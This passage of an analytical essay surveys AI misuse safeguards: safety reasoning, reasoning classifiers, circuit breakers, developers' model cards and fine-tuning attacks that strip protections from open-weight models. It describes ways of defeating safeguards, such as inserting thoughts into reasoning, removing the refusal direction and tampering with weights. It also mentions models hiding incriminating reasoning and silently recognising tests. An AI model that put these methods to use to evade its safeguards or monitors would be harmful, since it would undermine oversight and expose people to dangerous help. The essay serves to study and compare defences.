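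When the model did give unsafe answers, they tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. These two models differ in many other ways, but the matched pair showed a similar shift. An attack success rate wouldn't show this improvement because it counts every unsafe answer the same. But the prompts came from ordinary use, so the experiment can't show how well safe completion works against an attacker who adapts to it.

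### Results since then

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, so an attacker with a supply of similar prompts would need about 12 attempts on average instead of two or three, if each attempt succeeded or failed independently.

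OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fixed and multi-turn tests of the model without its production classifiers. Astra did better than earlier models on both. Attacker models wrote the fixed prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which makes those models look worse by comparison. But half the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra had not simply memorized that attacker's methods. In the multi-turn test, attackers adjusted to the model's answers, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts.

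Astra had also received new robustness training, and OpenAI doesn't separate its effect from that of reasoning about rules. The results therefore show that a reasoning model can become much harder to jailbreak, but not that the reasoning is responsible. Astra's chain of thought may also be less informative than its predecessor's, since OpenAI found that Astra could control it better and was less likely to write incriminating things in it.

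Outside OpenAI, studies of open reasoning models have found conditions under which reasoning doesn't help or does harm. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, so it is a poor substitute for other safety training. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning protected smaller open models against hidden instructions and attempts to extract secrets when attackers couldn't see the reasoning, but made the models less robust when they could.

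Whether attackers can see a model's reasoning could matter a lot, because the reasoning may contain something they can use even if the final answer is a perfect refusal. If, for example, each 100-token stretch of reasoning has a 1% chance of containing such material, the chance that it appears somewhere is about 10% over 1,000 tokens and 63% over 10,000. A company can hide the reasoning from its customers, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it.

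Attackers can also write part of a model's reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested an attack that inserts a short irrelevant thought there, much as prefilling inserts words into an answer. The smallest model in each family resisted the attack best.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes reasoning models that, even without an attacker, sometimes recognize a request as risky and then reason their way to answering it. It proposes training on corrected reasoning, with either the faulty steps rewritten or a self-check added at the end. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) concludes that writing a chain of thought significantly suppresses a model's existing safety behavior. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes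 unsafe behavior to the underlying base model.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's. More reasoning time may help a model that has learned to reason about safety rules, but a model that has learned only to solve problems may use that time to work out how to comply with harmful requests.

### Classifiers that reason

A developer can also put the reasoning into a separate classifier. OpenAI released two open-weight models of this kind, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, in October 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the models take a written policy, reason about how it applies to a piece of content, and label the content. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high and read the full chain of thought.

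Deliberative alignment trains the rules into the model, and constitutional classifiers learn theirs from synthetic examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the rules stay in the prompt, so a developer can change them without retraining the model. For example, a bakery that decides to protect its sourdough recipe can add a line to its existing policy and use it immediately.

The disadvantage is that these models are slower. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for subjects too subtle for a small classifier, for risks with too few examples to train one, and for cases where explaining a label well matters more than producing it quickly. This implies that an operator who has plenty of examples and needs fast responses may do better with an ordinary classifier.

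Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on an OpenAI test with several policies, slightly ahead of GPT-5 at 43.2%. Applying several policies is harder than checking one simple rule, but the scores still show that even a large model often misapplies written rules. OpenAI used the same approach internally, and in some launches safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computation. A cascade would let an operator reserve this reasoning for suspicious cases.

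### Reasoning and rerouting

Representation rerouting (RR) trains a model's internal states directly, without scoring the text it would write. Deliberative alignment trains the model's written reasoning and answers, and the internal states change only as a result. RR therefore needs examples of harmful text but no written rules, while deliberative alignment needs rules clear enough for a judge model to apply.

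RR adds no computation when the model runs. Reasoning does, because the model has to generate every token of it. A model that writes 900 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer generates four times as many tokens as it would for the answer alone. A reasoning model would do some of that reasoning anyway to answer well, so only the part about safety is extra. In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues try to train the benefits of safety reasoning into a model's weights so that it doesn't have to write the reasoning out, which would also give attackers less to read.

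The two methods differ most on ambiguous requests. RR can't give a partial answer because the altered weights either let the text continue or disrupt it, and it handled harmless requests that contained alarming words badly. A model trained for safe completion can give the harmless part of an answer and explain what it left out. When the request looks innocent, however, RR has an advantage in principle over training that depends on the user's apparent intent. The two requests about fireworks would lead to the same dangerous instructions, so RR should disrupt both. Safe completion relies on much the same idea, since it grades the answer instead of the request. In practice, the Crescendo experiments found that a model's internal states for identical harmful text changed with the preceding conversation, so RR doesn't fully deliver this advantage.

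No well-known study has compared RR with deliberative alignment on the same model, though less prominent work may have. It is also unclear whether anyone has successfully applied circuit breakers to a large reasoning model. *SAFEPATH* (2025), a safety method for reasoning models, cites both circuit breakers and RepBend, so researchers in this area know about them.

Applying RR to a reasoning model would raise a problem that ordinary chat models don't have, because the model may have to write about a danger in its reasoning to decide whether a request is dangerous. If RR treats the internal states behind that text as harmful, it could scramble reasoning that would have led to a sensible refusal. The retain set would probably need many examples of careful reasoning about dangerous subjects, and an attacker might then try to make a harmful answer resemble them.

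Other recent methods also combine reasoning with training or control of internal states. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* trains a reasoning model's internal states to register risk before the chain of thought begins, using a small text classifier as the teacher. It reports far fewer successful attacks and no loss of reasoning ability. *REACT* (2026) analyzes and controls internal states while the model reasons. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers them so that a refusal comes with an explanation and a constructive alternative, similar to safe completion.

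## What developers' own documents show about their choice

Outsiders mostly can't inspect the safeguards around a hosted model, so they depend on what its developer publishes. A safety framework sets out how a company intends to handle severe risks. A model card, also called a system card, describes one released model and its test results. Model cards are better evidence of what a company uses, because some measures in frameworks never reach a product.

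### xAI's plans and its products

xAI, which develops the Grok models, once considered circuit breakers by name. In a draft risk management framework from February 2025, xAI (2025) listed three safeguards that it might use: refusal training, circuit breakers, and filters on inputs and outputs. It cited Zou and colleagues and described their method as interrupting the internal representations responsible for hazardous output. But the draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, so it is evidence of interest in the method and not of its use.

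xAI planned to revise the framework within three months and took six. In the August version, xAI (2025) named safety training, system prompts, and input and output filters as the safeguards it was designing and deploying. It had dropped circuit breakers from the list without explanation. The filters look for requests that match a few steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting around controls on restricted supplies, and reply with a short refusal. Against cyberattacks, xAI relied on the model's basic refusals, because outside tests had placed its models below a human professional.

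xAI had also changed how it would judge its safeguards. The draft proposed limits on a model's scores in tests of dangerous knowledge, with 65% on the biology questions in WMDP as an example. (GPT-4 scored 82.2%.) The August framework instead required that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Disrupting a model's internal knowledge is an obvious way to lower a test score, while a filter is an obvious way to stop particular questions. The new criterion may therefore have removed one reason to try circuit breakers, though this is a guess.

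A limit of one in 20 gives little protection against a persistent user. If a model answers 5% of restricted questions, and each rewording is an independent attempt, 20 rewordings will produce at least one answer 64% of the time. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the framework would reduce risk very little, although the post considers the misuse plan less important than the plan for misaligned models.

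xAI's model cards describe what it went on to deploy. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), an input filter refused almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. Real-time safety monitoring was still only something that xAI might explore. The model had a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for software agents that ranges well beyond weapons, so narrow filters can leave a good deal to the model's own training.

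In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) again listed safety training, system prompts and filters, and also described moderation filters against cyberattacks. Grok 4.6, released that August, has filters on some of the products that offer it. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that a set of standard jailbreaks succeeded 0.04% of the time, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but the rate on StrongREJECT rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. xAI tested its production safeguards together, so these figures can't show how much the filters contributed.

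### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a different way of handling blocked requests. Classifiers check every request, and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers those on certain topics.

The topics include cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another), according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary, also lists requests about building cutting-edge AI. It reports that Fable can be set to refuse such requests outright, and that users see a message when the weaker model takes over.

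In its launch post, Anthropic said that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of exchanges that the final version of constitutional classifiers refused, because a session can contain many exchanges. A classifier that independently flagged 0.1% of exchanges would trigger in almost 5% of sessions with 50 exchanges each. Fable's classifiers also cover more subjects than the constitutional classifiers did.

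Anthropic also runs monitors that read a model's internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why the company wants more of them. Developers can catch some misbehavior by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

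*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an internal state into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the state from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

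Lindsey's team mainly wants to catch a model's own misbehavior, so these monitors don't replace the classifiers that stop users from getting dangerous help. The monitors only read internal states, whereas representation rerouting (RR) changes them.

### Safeguards in use

OpenAI trains its models to reason about safety rules and also uses classifiers in production, but it left the classifiers out of some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* describes the company's first Instant model to receive the safeguards for high capability in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind has put probes into public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

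The evidence for Meta is older. Llama 3 has refusal training, and developers can add Meta's LlamaGuard as a separate filter, but neither fact shows what protects Meta's 2026 models.

In the table, a question mark means that the safeguard's status is unknown, not that the company lacks it.

| | Training | Separate classifiers | Readers of internal states | Routing to another model | Account enforcement |
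|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Fine-tuning for alignment | On every request | Monitors in production | To Opus models | Misuse investigations |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning about rules, robustness training | In production | ? | ? | Bans (reported for GPT-5) |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini | Safety reasoning in at least one model | Tested as a second stage after a probe | Probes for cyberattack requests | ? | ? |
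| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | Refusal training | LlamaGuard, as an optional addition | ? | ? | ? |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | Refusal training, system prompts | On some products | ? | Never silently | May revoke access |

Anthropic had moved on to Fable 5.2 by December 2026, so the table is a better guide to each company's approach than to its newest release.

### Did Roger's prediction hold?

In June 2024, Fabien Roger predicted that within a year no AI lab would be using anything closer to circuit breakers than to probing and adversarial training. His prediction probably came true. During that year, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, Anthropic presented constitutional classifiers, and xAI published nothing on the subject beyond its draft. Gray Swan's Cygnet already used circuit breakers when Roger made the prediction, so he presumably meant larger developers.

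Nobody outside the companies can confirm which safeguards they use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, and any of them could use a safeguard without mentioning it in its policy. Roger also contributed to the outcome, since he worked on Anthropic's study of classifiers that need less compute.

His other prediction, that probes would match RR on the same data, had already proved wrong, so better probe scores in that comparison can't explain why developers went on to favor classifiers.

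### Possible reasons for the choice

Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, are the only developers known to have explained in print why they passed over circuit breakers, which they call short-circuiting. One drawback they list is that a defense built into the model is harder to patch than a separate classifier, which a company can retrain without changing the main model. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, Anthropic responded with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that this classifier raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

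Keeping the safeguards separate also lets a company offer one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some of the safeguards lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

However, a circuit breaker can also be detachable, because RR trains adapters that an operator could keep separate from the main weights. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the adapters have about 27 million parameters, so running them separately would add roughly a third of a percent to the computation. The operator could then remove or replace them for particular customers, but would still have to retest the model's ordinary abilities after every change, because the adapters affect every answer. Probes have a related drawback, because each depends on a particular version of the model.

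A classifier also produces a score, so an operator can choose a threshold and measure what it blocks. Anthropic evidently values this, since it tuned Fable's safeguards and published how often they triggered. But the idea that this led any company to prefer classifiers to circuit breakers is only an inference. RR also has adjustable settings, though changing them requires retraining.

Setting a threshold still means trading missed attacks against false alarms. According to the technology site TechSpot, Anthropic's Penn acknowledged that some harmless questions to Fable would go to the older model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* attributes this caution to Fable's hacking abilities, which without the safeguards would match those of Mythos. It predicts that Anthropic will keep its aggressive approach even as it reduces false alarms.

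Classifiers probably also appeal to companies because they can be confined to a few severe harms. xAI wrote in 2025 that its filters covered narrow topics, and in 2026 that it wanted Grok 4.6 to remain useful for legitimate engineering, research and creative work. xAI did not compare filters with circuit breakers, so this reason is also an inference.

The topics that classifiers cover tend to expand. The classifiers that gave Anthropic a low refusal rate in early 2025 covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and 5.1 that a large fraction of the biology questions it considers dual-use may go to an Opus model, and to expect this often in cybersecurity work. A developer can also narrow RR by choosing what it trains on. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on single categories of harm, though the protection extended to similar categories.

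Enforcement may also matter, although no developer appears to have given it as a reason for choosing classifiers. When a classifier flags a request, the operator can record it and close accounts with many flags. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5 or a model at least as capable. But RR could supply similar records, because the change in a model's internal states is easy to detect and software could log it whenever the breaker fires. Storing conversations also reduces customers' privacy, and people who lose one account can often open another.

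xAI does state that it wants redundant layers of protection, so that an attacker has to beat more than one. If refusal training and a classifier each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% get through. If the same attacks fool both, 10% do. Nasr and colleagues' attacks defeated several filters in combination, so independence is a generous assumption. It may be especially generous for probes, which Cunningham and colleagues warn could prove less robust than external classifiers when someone attacks them directly, partly because a probe is built into the model under attack.

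The argument for layers gives a company a reason to use a classifier, but it also supports adding circuit breakers, as Dan Hendrycks suggested in 2024. It therefore doesn't explain why a company would leave them out.

Anthropic has said it wants classifiers that use less compute, and its latest published design adds only about 1% to the compute needed for traffic to Claude Opus 4. This reduction helps explain why the company kept using classifiers, but not why it chose them over circuit breakers. The circuit-breaker method RR added no computation in 2024, while Anthropic's first low-refusal classifiers added 23.7%. Safeguards also require staff, and in the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them by moving people from other teams.

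For Fable 5, Anthropic also gave a reason that was mainly about customers. Penn told TechSpot that sending some requests to a weaker model was the most viable approach the company had considered, and the best way for users to get the most out of Fable. RR can't reroute requests alone. Other software would have to detect that the breaker had fired and send the request to the weaker model, in which case RR would be serving as a classifier.

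### Were circuit breakers tried on a frontier model?

These reasons make the preference for classifiers understandable, but they don't show that any large developer tested circuit breakers and found them worse. Most published experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes, partly retrained models and smaller classifiers, but not RR, so their objections to RR rest on engineering judgment rather than experiments. xAI may have tested circuit breakers between February and August 2025, or simply decided not to.

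The cost of training is unlikely to have prevented a trial of RR, which took about 20 minutes on one A100 GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model. xAI describes Grok 4.6 as part of a family at the scale of 1.5 trillion parameters, about 190 times as many. If training time grew in proportion, RR would need a little over 60 hours on the same type of GPU. This estimate ignores the difficulty of splitting the model across many GPUs, but a company that trains frontier models could afford a hundred times as much GPU time.

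A large developer could therefore have tried RR privately, disliked the results and never published them, or lost interest after researchers broke the smaller models. The absence of circuit breakers from published products is good evidence that developers found other methods easier to adopt, but we can infer little from it about how well RR would work on a frontier model. A public test on a large open-weight model, using the attacks that broke the small ones, would be much stronger evidence.

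### How much outsiders could see

In 2024, researchers could download a model with circuit breakers, read the training code and attack the model. They had no comparable access to most commercial safeguards. By early 2026 they knew considerably more about some of these safeguards, because Anthropic had published the design, computing overhead and some failures of its classifiers, and Google DeepMind had published similar details about its probes.

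Users can also observe some safeguards directly. Fable shows its message about the weaker model when a classifier has intervened, and *RefusalBench* separated the provider's blocks from a model's own refusals. Users might notice a circuit breaker if an answer suddenly turned to gibberish. However, an operator could replace the gibberish with a polite refusal, so a commercial chatbot that never produces gibberish may still have circuit breakers.

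Even detailed documents leave important gaps. The Grok 4.6 card states that some products have extra filters but does not identify all of them, so a researcher who tests one product can't assume that the results apply to another. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges the wider problem that the world can't see what happens inside AI labs. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators could find out which safeguards a company had tried and abandoned, and could publish the answer if the company allowed it.

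### What developers took from academic research

xAI adopted Li and colleagues' WMDP questions but does not list RMU, the unlearning method from the same paper, among its safeguards. Grok 4.6 answered 90.0% of the biology questions correctly with its production safeguards off, so whatever protection it has on this subject does not come from a lack of knowledge.

Developers now routinely use other academic tests too. OpenAI and xAI both report results on StrongREJECT, and xAI's multi-turn tests for Grok 4.6 include Crescendo, the kind of attack that circuit breakers did little to stop. Cunningham and colleagues included OR-Bench among their harmless prompts but warned that its many borderline cases would cause more false alarms than ordinary traffic.

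Probes were the most clearly successful method. Academic researchers had long used them to study what models represent, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind turned them into working safeguards. Zou and colleagues may have encouraged this, but probing is older than their paper, and Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work on it.

Adaptive testing has spread too. Cunningham and colleagues cite the image-classifier studies of Carlini and others to explain why their own results on stored attacks were not enough. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system met the goal in October, three months early. Anthropic compared the system with bounties that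 ran from April to September, but only on the classifiers for biological weapons, and judged the result itself.

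## Open-weight models, where a separate classifier can be removed

A separate classifier loses most of its advantages once a developer publishes a model's weights. Whoever runs the model can leave out a classifier such as Meta's LlamaGuard, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Only safeguards in the weights themselves come with every copy. Circuit breakers ought to work well for open-weight models, since a developer can merge the adapters from representation rerouting (RR) into the weights.

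But anyone who has the weights can also change them. Zou and colleagues did not let attackers fine-tune the model in their 2024 tests. Later researchers have tested fine-tuning as a form of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal states.

The released circuit-breaker models could not have kept harmful answers from a determined user, because the original Llama-3 and Mistral models are also public. The tampering experiments matter for a developer who would publish only the protected version of a model.

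### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering the training data would protect a model better than suppressing its knowledge afterwards. No jailbreak could get the rye recipe out of the bakery's assistant if the model had never learned it.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms related to hazardous biology, about 8 to 9% of the documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents during the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

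O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark that Li and colleagues built for unlearning. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so O'Brien's team removed the 405 that three other models could answer without seeing the question. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strongly filtered one 35.4%; guessing would give 25%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, they scored 36.3% and 24.4%. Strong filtering lowered accuracy on a broad test of knowledge from 44.9% to 43.2%, while the milder filter lowered it only to 44.8%.

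They also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, using text on hazardous biology. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse in the harder format.

### How much fine-tuning each withstood

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on papers about hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the study, the model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only minor tampering. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored noticeably lower at the end. The researchers estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as defenses added after training.

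Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, with or without added latent adversarial training, but didn't change the filtered models' scores. Someone who adapts a model for a harmless purpose could therefore remove its circuit breakers by accident.

The 10,000-step attack that filtering withstood took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so surviving it is limited evidence of robustness. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing time, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. EleutherAI therefore claims only that filtering resists tampering, and doesn't expect it to hold against unlimited good data.

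The unfiltered model in this experiment also had less of the tested knowledge than a current model. It scored 52.8% on the full set of questions, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores about 70%. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology that a filter leaves in.

Filtering probably works better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive messages, which doesn't require rare knowledge.

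### When the prompt contains the answer

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

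Circuit breaking helped here because it responds to the subject of the text, wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the answer was in the prompt. Combining filtering with circuit breaking also worked better than either method alone against prompts with 16 worked examples and against attacks on the models' internal states.

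No combination withstood fine-tuning when the researchers also supplied the abstract. Presumably the fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaker and the abstract supplied the missing knowledge. At the bakery, a customer could retrain the assistant until it talked about rye again, then paste in a recipe from elsewhere and ask for help with it. But a customer who already has the recipe gains less from the assistant, and O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about models that search the web.

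### Does the low-rank change explain it?

There are good reasons to expect RR to come off easily. Suppose W is one of the model's original weight matrices and BA is the product of the adapter's two thin matrices. The protected model then uses

W + BA

and the original W is still there as part of the sum. A new adapter equal to −BA would restore it exactly, and that adapter would be no larger than the first. RR also takes only 150 training steps, so it would be surprising if undoing it took many thousands. An attacker doesn't know BA, but fine-tuning only has to find some change that works about as well.

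Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, provide a way to check whether the low rank is the cause. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three of which trained low-rank adapters. They then ran five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table gives WMDP biology scores in percent for the best version of each method. The last column gives the share of the accuracy lost from the original model's 70% that the best tampering attack restored.

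| Method | Low-rank? | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM, imitates a model without the knowledge | Yes | 24 | 38 | 71 | All |
| GradDiff, raises prediction error on hazardous text | Yes | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93% |
| RR | Yes | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91% |
| RepNoise, pushes harmful states towards noise | No | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88% |
| PB&J, projects harmful states away | No | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85% |
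| RMU with latent adversarial training | No | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84% |
| RMU | No | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70% |
| TAR, trains against simulated fine-tuning | No | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19% |

The low-rank defenses were removed most completely, but most of the others were removed nearly as completely. TAR was the exception, though its models' output was often not fluent, which left them barely useful. The methods differ in many ways other than rank, so even the modest gap in the table may have another cause.

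A better explanation is that all these methods leave most of the knowledge in place and only block its use. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier study by Jain and others, which describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that survive. This explanation fits well with a result from Che and colleagues, in which a single training step on 64 examples of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The model can't have learned that much about bioweapons from one step on harmless papers.

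Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks used very little training. They write that all of them took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, although their list of settings includes runs of up to 50 steps on 400 examples.

RR still came first in their overall ranking, which combined low hazardous knowledge with preserved general ability. That ranking was calculated before any attack, so a developer who relied on it would have chosen a method that lost nine-tenths of its effect after tampering.

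### Tests of durable safeguards in 2026

These two studies used RR to suppress biology knowledge. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the circuit-breaker model released by Zou and colleagues, along with 20 other open-weight models, on harmful requests. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering and searched 40 configurations of each. They counted an attack only if the model's score on a broad knowledge test stayed within 10% of the original, because a tampered model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker.

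On StrongREJECT, which scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88, so circuit breakers can't have lowered the worst case by more than 0.14. Simko and colleagues' contrastive version of circuit breaking reached 0.87. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but it scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

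Size gave no protection either. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version 0.83.

Some defenses look much better against a weak attacker than against a strong one. Hossain and colleagues tuned one called Booster against an attack limited to 64 steps with 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, every version of the defenses they tuned this way still had a harmfulness score of 0.82 or higher.

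Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that this weakness is built into how such defenses work. They reviewed 15 defenses and found that each relies on narrow assumptions about the attacker, such as a short simulated attack or a small change to the weights. The developer must choose a defense before release, and the attacker can then train for longer.

They tested six of the defenses, not including circuit breakers, on four models at three learning rates. After three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, all 72 defended models were more harmful than at release, with a large average increase of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models' harmfulness ended within 0.013 of the undefended model's. The one clear success was a defense called VAA, which kept harmfulness low throughout on Zephyr-7B. In several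 other runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, which is a partial success for the defender.

Attackers may not need fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal states with far fewer resources and without changing any weights. One way is to remove the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. A defense could therefore pass every fine-tuning test and still fail against these attacks.

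### What current open-weight models contain

Developers have published little about the safeguards they build into open-weight models. UK AISI, the government institute that reported *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, writes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have each reported investigating how to filter harmful data out of pretraining. They haven't made public their current methods or how well these work, so it is unclear how many open-weight models released in 2026 had filtered training data, or whether any had circuit breakers.

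The open-weight models Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 almost never refused the plainly harmful prompts in *RefusalBench*, so an attacker would hardly need to tamper with them, at least for requests of that kind.

The gap in ability between open and closed models also seems to be narrowing. O'Brien and colleagues put it at six to twelve months in 2025, and Hossain and colleagues put it at several months in 2026. At that pace, an ability that a company now guards with classifiers could be available in a downloadable model without those classifiers in well under a year.

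### What prompt attacks miss

A prompt attack can fail because the model lacks the knowledge or because the attacker hasn't found the right words, and tampering helps to distinguish the two. The best prompt attack on RR raised its biology score by two points, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence of successful unlearning, but tampering raised it by 40.

In Che and colleagues' study, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models they built or downloaded for the biology tests. It matched or beat UK AISI's private prompt attack, which most of the researchers couldn't see, on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning also took less computation, needing at most a few dozen passes through the model, while GCG needed thousands.

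Che and colleagues therefore recommend tampering tests for closed models too, as a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might achieve. The estimate can greatly overstate what ordinary customers can achieve, because they can't fine-tune the model. If a company kept an RR model's weights secret, the 28% score under prompt attack would be a better estimate for its customers than the 66% score under tampering, until someone found a better prompt or stole the weights.
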